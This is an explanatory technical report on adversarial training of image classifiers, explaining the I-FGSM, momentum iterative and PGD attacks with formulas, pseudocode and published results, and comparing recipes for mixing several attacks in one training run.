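# Adversarial training with a mixture of iterative attacks: I-FGSM, the momentum iterative method and PGD

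## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist inputs altered to fool it. An attack algorithm alters the training inputs, and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. Some practitioners use several attack algorithms in the same training run, hoping to keep the model from learning to resist only one. They usually combine three closely related attacks: the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), the momentum iterative method (MIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Researchers disagree about whether the mixture is necessary, and their disagreement concerns what an attack computes and how training uses the result.

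Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong label. The problem is older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. The definition has changed little since 2013. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one and is meant to cause a wrong output. In practice, researchers also use the term for any input an attack algorithm produces, whether or not it causes an error.

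### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier with parameters θ takes an input x, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

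Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds θ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x, which the same backpropagation routine computes. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input and has to keep it small, since a large enough change would turn the image into a picture of something else. The limit on its size is the perturbation budget, ε. Most of the work on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD measures δ by its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute value among its entries. A common budget is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108.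 Every value in the image may change by the full amount at once. Some papers, such as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), count in pixel values and write the same budget as ε = 8.

The budget is meant to limit an attacker to changes that don't alter what a person sees in the image, but it doesn't always do so. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the images apart. The reported accuracy therefore reflected a weak attack.

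### What the attacker knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can compute its gradients directly. An attacker without the parameters can compute the perturbation on another model, called the source model, and submit the result to the target, which is called a transfer attack. These attacks often work. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely separate data.

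The strength of an attack depends heavily on the source model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. They ran the same seven-step PGD attack on it, with a budget of 8/255, using gradients from three sources. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with the network's own gradients and to 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy. The attack had almost no effect with gradients from a copy trained only on clean images, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

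### The fast gradient sign method

All three algorithms in the mixture build on a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as if it were linear in the input. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to x. If the loss really is linear, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

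The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while each δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. No term in the sum depends on any other, so the attacker can settle each pixel value separately: where gᵢ is positive, raise the value by ε, and where gᵢ is negative, lower it by ε. The solution is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. No other perturbation within the budget does better.

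The derivation also shows why invisible changes can do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the average absolute entry of the gradient is m, a budget of 8/255 is enough to raise a linear loss by about 96m, although each number changes by at most about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its contributions are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so they mostly cancel.

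FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, where the loss is a nonlinear but increasing function of a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The FGSM formula is only an approximation for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues believed that these networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much, and even that their linearity causes adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is evidence against that explanation. FGSM still fools ordinary networks much of the time, but if the gradient changes along the way, one full-sized step will often miss the worst point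 within the budget. I-FGSM, MIM and PGD therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the data small. It asks nothing about inputs near the data, so there is no particular reason to expect good behaviour there. Mądry and colleagues changed the objective to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

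The inner maximisation is the attack. For one input and fixed parameters, it finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over inputs and their labels, an average written as 𝔼. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, notes that the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the parameters the defender has chosen.

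The formula does not specify an attack algorithm. If the inner maximum is low enough for some input, no perturbation within the budget fools the model on that input, whichever algorithm is used to search for one. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly at every training step for a network of useful size. An attack provides only a lower bound. If PGD finds a perturbation with a loss of 3, the true maximum is at least 3 and may be higher. A model can therefore look safe during training because the attack missed stronger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues remark that training against several adversaries amounts to a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximum, which is probably the most natural way to think about mixing attacks. Experiments are needed to determine whether the extra algorithms find anything that a single good one misses.

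### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, break the procedure into a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and their true labels from the training set.
2. Hold the parameters at their current values and run the attack on each input, which gives a perturbation δ.
3. Compute the loss at x + δ with the true label y, and update the parameters to lower it.

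The loop then repeats with a new batch and the updated parameters. Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although changing the parameters would also change the perturbation that the attack finds. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient taken at the point where the maximum occurs. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this case, since neural networks are not smooth functions and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that the updates nevertheless lowered the worst-case loss consistently. According to the tutorial chapter, the procedure works better in practice the closer the attack comes to the true maximum.

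Adversarial training methods differ in how many clean inputs they keep. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and FGSM versions of each input equal weight in the loss. Kurakin and colleagues, who worked with the much larger ImageNet dataset, replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images. The amount of computation depends mostly on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD, which require seven gradient computations before the one that updates the parameters, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

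Adversarial training greatly reduces error under attack on easy data. In the tutorial chapter, a small network adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an error rate of 2.8% under a 20-step attack, compared with 71% for the same network after ordinary training. CIFAR-10 is harder. The network Mądry and colleagues trained on it kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

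Random noise can't replace adversarial examples in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of test images perturbed with FGSM. Training the same kind of network on FGSM examples had reduced that error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Fresh and precomputed examples

Step 2 of the loop attacks the current model. It takes less computation to train a model on clean data, attack it once, store the altered images and add them to the training set of a new model. People call both procedures adversarial training. The glossary definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the training set include adversarial examples, which fits both. NIST describes examples "generated iteratively during training", which fits only the loop. Some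 procedures fall in between. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of it.

Fresh examples can exploit any weakness that appears as the parameters change, starting at the next step. Stored examples do not change, so for the new model they are transfer attacks from an older one. The model can learn to label them correctly while other perturbations within the same budget still fool it. Transfer attacks can be much weaker than attacks that use the model's own gradients. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, perturbations from the clean-trained copy reduced the robust network's accuracy by about one percentage point, while perturbations from its own gradients reduced it by 37.

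Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, used stored adversarial examples to compare single attacks with combinations of them. They trained detectors from scratch on sets of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. The adversarial images for both training and testing came from the original clean-trained detectors. They call one test condition "white box" because the source and target share an architecture and a dataset. However, they did not compute gradients on the retrained detectors, so all of these tests are transfer attacks in the terms used here. A low attack success rate in such a test shows that a retrained detector resists perturbations made against the original detectors, but does not show whether it would resist an attacker who has its parameters. The same caution applies to any evidence for mixing attacks that relies on stored examples.

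### Three meanings of "ensemble"

The literature on combining attacks uses the word "ensemble" inconsistently. For Serrano and colleagues, "Ensemble" training means that several attack algorithms generate the examples, in their case FGSM, PGD and a frequency-based attack. In the best-known paper with the word in its title, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by Tramèr and colleagues, it means that the examples come from several source models. Serrano and colleagues call this "Surrogate" training, yet they cite Tramèr's paper as an instance of training on both PGD and FGSM, so even specialists mix up the two meanings. In machine learning at large, as in NIST's definition of ensemble learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined, for instance by voting.

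Using several attack algorithms, using several source models, and having classifiers vote are separate design choices. One can train a single classifier with three attack algorithms and no source model other than itself, or with PGD alone on perturbations from five source models, and neither procedure involves a vote. This report covers training with I-FGSM, MIM and PGD together, which is an ensemble of attack algorithms, though "attack mixture" is a safer name for it than "ensemble".

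## How I-FGSM, the momentum method and PGD work

I-FGSM, PGD and MIM all replace FGSM's single full-sized step with several smaller ones. They differ in their starting point, their step size, and whether earlier gradients affect the direction of the next step.

In the formulas below, x_t is the altered input after t steps, T is the number of steps, and α is the step size, which is how much one step changes each pixel value.

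### I-FGSM

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the simplest of the three attacks in 2016 as the "basic iterative method", which is why many papers and libraries call it BIM. It repeats the FGSM step with a small α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

The clipping function treats each pixel value separately. If a step has carried a value more than ε away from its original, the function returns it to the edge of the budget, and it does the same for values that have left the valid range of 0 to 255. In pseudocode:

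```
I-FGSM(x, y, ε, α, T)
    x_adv ← x
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of the loss at x_adv
        x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(g)
        clip x_adv to [x − ε, x + ε] and to [0, 255]
    return x_adv
```

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, gives one reason for this: every step reaches the edge of a small box around the current point, so the attack progresses quickly even where the gradient is tiny.

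Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1, in pixel values, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 5 steps for a budget of ε = 4, 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16. At ε = 8, the ten steps could change a pixel value by 10, so clipping is needed to limit the change to 8.

Many later papers set α = ε/T instead. The steps then add up to exactly ε, so no value can leave the budget, even without clipping. However, a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step, and each step in the other direction leaves it 2α short. With ε = 8 and T = 10, one such step leaves the value changed by 6.4 instead of 8.

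In the first large test of I-FGSM, with ε = 16, an ordinary Inception v3, a large image classifier, still labelled 25.9% of the attacked ImageNet images correctly. A year later, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) reported in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that I-FGSM, with the same ε and only ten steps, fooled the same architecture on 100% of their test images. They had kept only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, which should make a perfect score harder to reach. The settings alone don't explain such a large gap, so some of it probably comes from the implementations or the trained networks.

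### PGD

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training in 2017 begins at a random point within the budget:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

Each entry of u is drawn uniformly at random between −ε and ε. Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The L-infinity budget limits each pixel value independently, so clipping produces the nearest allowed point, and Π and Clip are the same operation here.

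```
PGD(x, y, ε, α, T)
    x_adv ← x + uniform noise in [−ε, ε]
    clip x_adv to [0, 255]
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of the loss at x_adv
        x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(g)
        clip x_adv to [x − ε, x + ε] and to [0, 255]
    return x_adv
```

The name PGD can be confusing because projected gradient descent, in optimisation, is a general method that steps along the gradient itself, while this attack steps along the gradient's sign to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the step size easier to set: a step of 2 changes a pixel's value by 2, whatever the scale of the gradient. In their competition report, Kurakin and colleagues call the name "somewhat confusing", partly because I-FGSM also uses the gradient and projects in the same way. They say the two attacks differ only in their starting point.

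On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of size 2, and their strongest test attack took 20 such steps. Seven steps can change a pixel by at most 14, so a perturbation that starts at −8 can reach only +6, short of the limit of +8. On MNIST, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, so a perturbation that starts at −0.3 can reach only +0.1.

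A random start also lets an attacker run the attack from several points and keep the most damaging result. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy under one 40-step run per image, 90.4% under 20 such runs, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. They saw no need for restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up. They also conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and the case for training on a single strong attack depends largely on that conjecture.

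### The momentum iterative method

Dong and colleagues kept the clean starting point of I-FGSM and changed the direction of the steps. Their method, MI-FGSM or MIM for short, adds the new gradient to a running total and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

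The running total of gradients starts at g₀ = 0, and the step size is α = ε/T. Momentum comes from Boris Polyak's 1964 heavy-ball method, in which the search moves like a heavy ball that rolls through small bumps.

```
MIM(x, y, ε, μ, T)
    α ← ε / T
    x_adv ← x,  total ← 0
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of the loss at x_adv
        total ← μ · total + g / (sum of absolute values of g)
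        x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(total)
        clip x_adv to [0, 255]
    return x_adv
```

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. Dong and colleagues added this division because they noticed that the size of the gradient varied a lot from step to step. With cross-entropy loss, for instance, the gradient is usually very small while the classifier is confident in the true label, and grows as the attack begins to work. Without the division, the later gradients could far outweigh the earlier ones. I-FGSM and PGD don't need it, because dividing a single gradient by a positive number doesn't change any of its signs.

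The decay factor μ determines how much weight old gradients keep. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps back has an eighth of the weight of the current one. At μ = 1 all gradients count equally, and above 1 the oldest count most. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, computing perturbations on Inception v3 and testing them on three other networks. The success rate on each of the three had a single peak near μ = 1.0, which became the standard setting. Dong and colleagues usually ran the attack for ten steps.

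### How the attacks reduce to one another

If the step size and number of steps match, MIM reduces to I-FGSM when its decay factor μ is 0, and PGD does when it starts from the clean input. With μ = 0, MIM's running total contains only the current gradient, so its sign is the one I-FGSM uses. With a single step of size ε from the clean input, all three attacks become FGSM. The decay factor has no effect in that case because there is no earlier gradient to add.

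Software also makes it easy to combine these ingredients, for example by adding momentum to PGD. Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, offers BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM separately, along with an "Ultimate PGD" that has options for both momentum and a random start. By default, its random start is off and its decay factor is 1.0, so the default settings run MIM despite the attack's name. In Foolbox, another attack library, the basic iterative attack and PGD take the same parameters, including a switch for the random start, and differ only in their default values.

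These defaults differ widely. The table converts the common settings to a budget of 8 pixel values. The last column multiplies the step size by the number of steps, which gives the most a pixel value could change if nothing limited the total change.

| Settings | Attack | Start | Step size | Steps | Greatest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | I-FGSM | clean | 1 | 10 | 10 |
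| Mądry and colleagues, training | PGD | random | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Dong and colleagues | MIM | clean | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Torchattacks | I-FGSM | clean | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Torchattacks | PGD | random | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Torchattacks | MIM | clean | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Foolbox | I-FGSM | clean | 1.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Foolbox | PGD | random | 0.27 | 40 | 10.7 |

Two researchers who both run "PGD with default settings" at this budget may thus have used ten steps of 2 or forty steps of about a quarter. MIM in Torchattacks doesn't follow the ε/T rule either. Its steps are two and a half times as long, so it has to clip the perturbation to the budget, which the original algorithm doesn't need to do. Papers also define I-FGSM differently, some with clipping and a free step size, others with α = ε/T and no clipping. A paper that reports training on "I-FGSM, MIM and PGD" therefore specifies its attacks only if it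 also gives the starting points, step sizes and numbers of steps.

### One pixel, four steps

The same gradients can lead the three attacks to different pixel values, as an example with a single pixel shows. The example uses ε = 8 and four steps of size 2, which follows the ε/T rule. It assumes that the pixel's normalised gradient is +0.6 at the first step, then −0.2, +0.1 and −0.3, in all three attacks. PGD's random start is +3, and MIM uses μ = 1. The table gives the change from the original pixel value after each step.

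| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM | MIM's running total | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +2 | +0.6 | +2 | +5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | +4 | +3 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +2 | +0.5 | +6 | +5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | +8 | +3 |

I-FGSM reverses direction each time the gradient changes sign and ends at 0, where it began. MIM ends at +8, the edge of the budget, because the large first gradient keeps the accumulated gradient positive throughout. PGD starts at +3, makes the same moves as I-FGSM, and ends back at +3. If it had started at +7, the first step would have taken it to +9, the projection would have brought it back to +8, and it would have finished at +6.

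The decay factor also changes the outcome. At μ = 0.5, the running totals are +0.6, +0.1, +0.15 and −0.225, so MIM moves up three times and down once, ending at +4. At μ = 0, it ends at 0, as I-FGSM does. FGSM uses only the first gradient and moves straight to +8.

The example is artificial in two ways. Its normalised gradients are larger than those of a real image, where the absolute values of thousands of entries add up to 1, but only the signs and relative sizes matter here. More seriously, its gradients don't depend on the path, whereas in a real attack they do. I-FGSM and MIM always take the same first step, so their second gradients are also the same, but after that they may reach different points and have different gradients. PGD's gradients differ from the start.

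The example does not show that MIM is the better attack. If raising the value from 0 increases the loss and raising it beyond +2 lowers the loss, the best value for this pixel is probably between 0 and +2. I-FGSM stays close to that value, while MIM moves past it because its update still includes an old gradient. This could make the attack weaker on the model that supplied the gradients. Momentum helps mainly when the attacker uses the result against a different model.

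### Why momentum helps transfer

Before MIM, Kurakin and colleagues recommended one-step attacks for attackers without access to the target model, because they had found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well. But one-step attacks were often too weak on the source model itself.

Dong and colleagues tested all three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16, running the iterative attacks for ten steps. The table shows the attack success rates for perturbations computed on Inception v3. None of the four networks was adversarially trained.

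| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MIM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

I-FGSM always fooled the source model but transferred worse than FGSM. MIM did equally well on the source and more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on the other networks. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other three networks as the source, giving twelve pairs of source and target. MIM had the highest success rate in every pair, between about 1.8 and 3 times that of I-FGSM. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairs.

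Their explanation treats an attack as a kind of training, with the perturbation as the model and the source model as the training data. Networks trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has its own odd regions where the loss is high. I-FGSM follows the source model's current gradient at every step and easily ends up in one of these regions, where the perturbation is fitted to the source model and has little effect on other networks. MIM's running total of gradients averages out changes in direction that don't persist. Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which shows how closely their directions agree, and found it was higher with momentum. MIM therefore keeps a steadier direction, though this doesn't prove that the steadier direction takes it past the odd regions.

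They also suggested a more mundane reason, which is that a stable direction leaves more pixel values near the edge of the budget and so makes the perturbation larger in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. I-FGSM and MIM may both stay within an L-infinity budget of 8 while one uses far more of it, as in the pixel example. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε, so this would also explain why it transfers better than I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues did not separate the two effects, for example by comparing perturbations of equal L2 norm, and both may contribute.

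Running I-FGSM for more steps makes its perturbations transfer less well to other networks. Dong and colleagues found that its success on them declined between one and ten steps, while MIM's stayed high. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline for perturbations transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. I-FGSM's success fell from 37.1% at two steps to 15.5% at twenty. MIM's also declined, so momentum seems to reduce the problem without removing it. The comparison also shows that an attack can succeed on a known model and still transfer poorly. AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks that researchers use to test defences, fooled the ResNet-50 source 99.5% of the time but Inception v3 only 13.9% of the time, less often than I-FGSM did.

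By current standards, MIM is a modest transfer attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred methods under common settings, with a budget of 16/255 and, for most of them, ten steps of 1.6/255. With a ResNet-50 source, I-FGSM fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 36.5% of images, FGSM on 54.6% and MIM on 57.9%. MIM's lead over FGSM was 3.3 percentage points, much smaller than in the 2017 experiments. On ViT, a vision transformer with a very different architecture, the rates were 7.5%, 11.9% and 14.5%.

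MIM averaged 38.3% over thirteen models, including the source and five defences. MEF, the best of the other attacks that changed only the gradient calculation, averaged 77.5%. It samples points around the current one to look for a flat region of high loss. Most of these newer methods still contain a momentum term, and Wang and colleagues list its steadying effect among the general lessons of their review.

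One of the target models had been adversarially trained, and the choice of attack made little difference to its error rate, which was 40.0% with FGSM, 39.7% with I-FGSM and 40.6% with MIM. These figures include any images the model would have misclassified without an attack.

The transfer results don't show whether MIM is useful for training. When training attacks the current model, an attack's value depends on how high a loss it finds on that model. I-FGSM and MIM both fool an ordinary source model almost every time, so their success rates don't show whether one finds a higher loss than the other. MIM's better transfer matters more directly when the training examples come from other models, or when the trained model has to face attackers who don't have its parameters.

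### The choice of step size

The sign function also causes a problem near the end of an attack. Since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, a sign step can be written as

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i .$$

A sign step is an ordinary gradient step whose step size for pixel i is α/|gᵢ|. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* to relate PGD to the standard projected gradient method. Near a maximum the gradient shrinks towards zero, so ordinary gradient steps also shrink and the search can converge. A sign step stays the same length however close the maximum is, so the pixel value keeps overshooting it, as in the I-FGSM column of the example. Sign methods never converge on some simple convex problems. This does limited harm in an attack, because many pixel values end up at the edge of the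 budget, where the projection holds them in place.

The same paper points out a practical drawback of setting α = ε/T. The step size depends on the planned number of steps, so a ten-step attack differs from the first ten steps of a twenty-step attack. Testing whether more steps would help therefore requires starting again from the clean input, whereas an attack with a fixed α, such as the usual PGD, can continue from where it stopped.

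In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao and colleagues replaced the sign function in MIM with a separate multiplier for each pixel value, which can fall during the attack but never rise. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 then fooled VGG-16 on 67.2% of images, up from 59.4% with ordinary MIM, and Inception v3 on 41.3%, up from 36.3%. The gain on the transformer-based PiT was only 0.2 points. They also proved that the new attack converges if the loss is concave within the budget, meaning that it has no separate peaks where the attack could get stuck. They argue that this assumption is mild for such a small region. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because they tuned its step size but left the older attacks at their standard settings.

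Steps can also be too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) studied classifiers that detect cyberattacks from tables of normalised features, and at first found PGD weaker than FGSM. A reviewer found this odd, so the paper repeated the attack with different step sizes. PGD grew steadily stronger as α increased from 0.01 and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. At least for the larger budgets, PGD was more likely weak at small α because it could not move far enough than because projection cut its steps short, which is the paper's explanation. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so most of a budget of 0.3 is out of reach from the clean input. Projection is a less likely reason because it leaves a value on the edge of the budget, where FGSM would also have put it.

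The result of comparing two attacks can thus depend more on their step sizes than on momentum or random starts. If MIM uses steps of 0.8 and PGD uses steps of 2, and training on both works better than training on either alone, the benefit may come from having two step sizes. One way to avoid this problem is to use APGD, which adjusts the step size α as it runs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe it as PGD with adaptive step-size control in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*.

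## Ways to combine several attacks in one training run

For each image, the model can train on one of the three attacks (I-FGSM, MIM or PGD), on all of them, or on only the one that does the most damage. In the recipes below, K is the number of attacks, δₖ is the perturbation that attack k finds for an input x on the current model, and ε is the budget that all the attacks share.

### One attack at random per batch

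The cheapest way to mix attacks is to draw one for each batch, choosing attack k with probability pₖ.

```
RANDOM CHOICE
    for each batch (x, y):
        draw k from 1 … K with probabilities p
        δ ← attack k on the current model
        update θ to lower L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

Averaged over many batches, these updates work towards

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\Big].$$

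The simplest way to draw an attack at random for each batch is to give all K attacks the same probability, 1/K. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, worry that drawing the same attack several times in a row could pull the parameters away from values that resist the others. With three equally likely attacks, the chance that a given one is missing from ten batches in a row is only about 1.7%. During training, their method estimates how much training on each attack has recently improved robustness to all of them, and draws the more helpful attacks more often.

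Using the attacks in a fixed rotation, one per batch, avoids gaps. The trainer in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does this when a user gives it several attacks, according to the documentation page *art.defences.trainer*.

*AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) presents a PyTorch toolkit that can choose attacks at random. According to its documentation, *Adversarial Defenses*, the toolkit's ensemble adversarial generator randomly picks one attack from a pool of attacks and one model from a pool of models, then computes the perturbations with that pair. To train on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD alone, a user would put the three attacks in one pool and only the model under training in the other. If the user added four pretrained models and all five models were equally likely to be picked, only a fifth of the draws would use the gradients of the model under training. The rest would produce transfer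 attacks.

### The batch divided among the attacks

Every update can include all the attacks at no extra cost if each one perturbs a different part of the batch.

```
BATCH DIVISION
    for each batch (x, y):
        split the batch at random into K equal groups
        for k = 1 … K:
            δ for group k ← attack k on the current model
        update θ to lower the mean of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the batch
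```

Splitting each batch equally among K attacks has the same objective as random choice with pₖ = 1/K, but the proportions hold within each batch. MindArmour, a security library for the MindSpore framework, uses this method. According to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.defenses.adversarial_defense*, the library calculates how many images to replace with adversarial versions, divides that number by the number of attacks, and rounds down. If half of a 32-image batch is to be adversarial and there are three attacks, each attack gets five images.

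Division also affects batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using their mean and variance over the batch. Division computes these statistics over a mix of attacks, whereas random choice computes them over one attack at a time. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, consider this mixing harmful when the attacks are very different, so they give clean inputs and each family of attacks their own normalisation layers. They assume that attacks within a family produce similar distributions. If so, I-FGSM, MIM and PGD could share one set of layers, and the difference between random choice and division should be small.

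### The average loss over all attacks (AVG)

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two recipes that run every attack on every image. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the results:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\Big].$$

```
AVG
    for each batch (x, y):
        for k = 1 … K:
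            δ_k ← attack k on the current model
        update θ to lower the mean of L(θ, x + δ_k, y) over k and the batch
```

AVG has the same objective as random choice with equal probabilities. It computes the whole sum at each update, while random choice estimates the sum from one term, so AVG's updates are less noisy but require K times as much attack computation. The noise reduction is probably modest with three similar attacks, because three perturbed copies of one photograph provide less information than three different photographs would.

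Lo and Patel write AVG as a sum, without the factor 1/K. Under simple gradient descent, summing three losses has the same effect as averaging them and tripling the learning rate. Switching from one attack to a summed loss over three may therefore unintentionally change the effective learning rate.

### The highest loss for each example (MAX)

Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy also runs every attack, but trains only on the most damaging result for each image:

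$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{1\le k\le K} L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\Big].$$

```
MAX
    for each batch (x, y):
        for k = 1 … K:
            δ_k ← attack k on the current model
            loss_k ← L(θ, x + δ_k, y), separately for each image
        for each image: δ ← the δ_k with the highest loss_k
        update θ to lower L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

Tramèr and Boneh designed AVG and MAX for attacks that may make different kinds of change, such as small pixel changes and rotations. In that setting, AVG aims to lower the average error across the kinds of change, while MAX aims to lower the error against an attacker who picks the worst kind for each image.

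I-FGSM, MIM and PGD all search the same set of perturbations, so the two goals coincide. If each attack found the true maximum, all three would return the same loss, and AVG and MAX would be equivalent. They differ here only because the attacks are imperfect:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\;\le\;\max_k L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

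MAX gives the better estimate of the inner maximum, so it is the recipe closest to a more exhaustive search. Running PGD from three random starts and keeping the result with the highest loss is a special case of MAX in which all three attacks are PGD.

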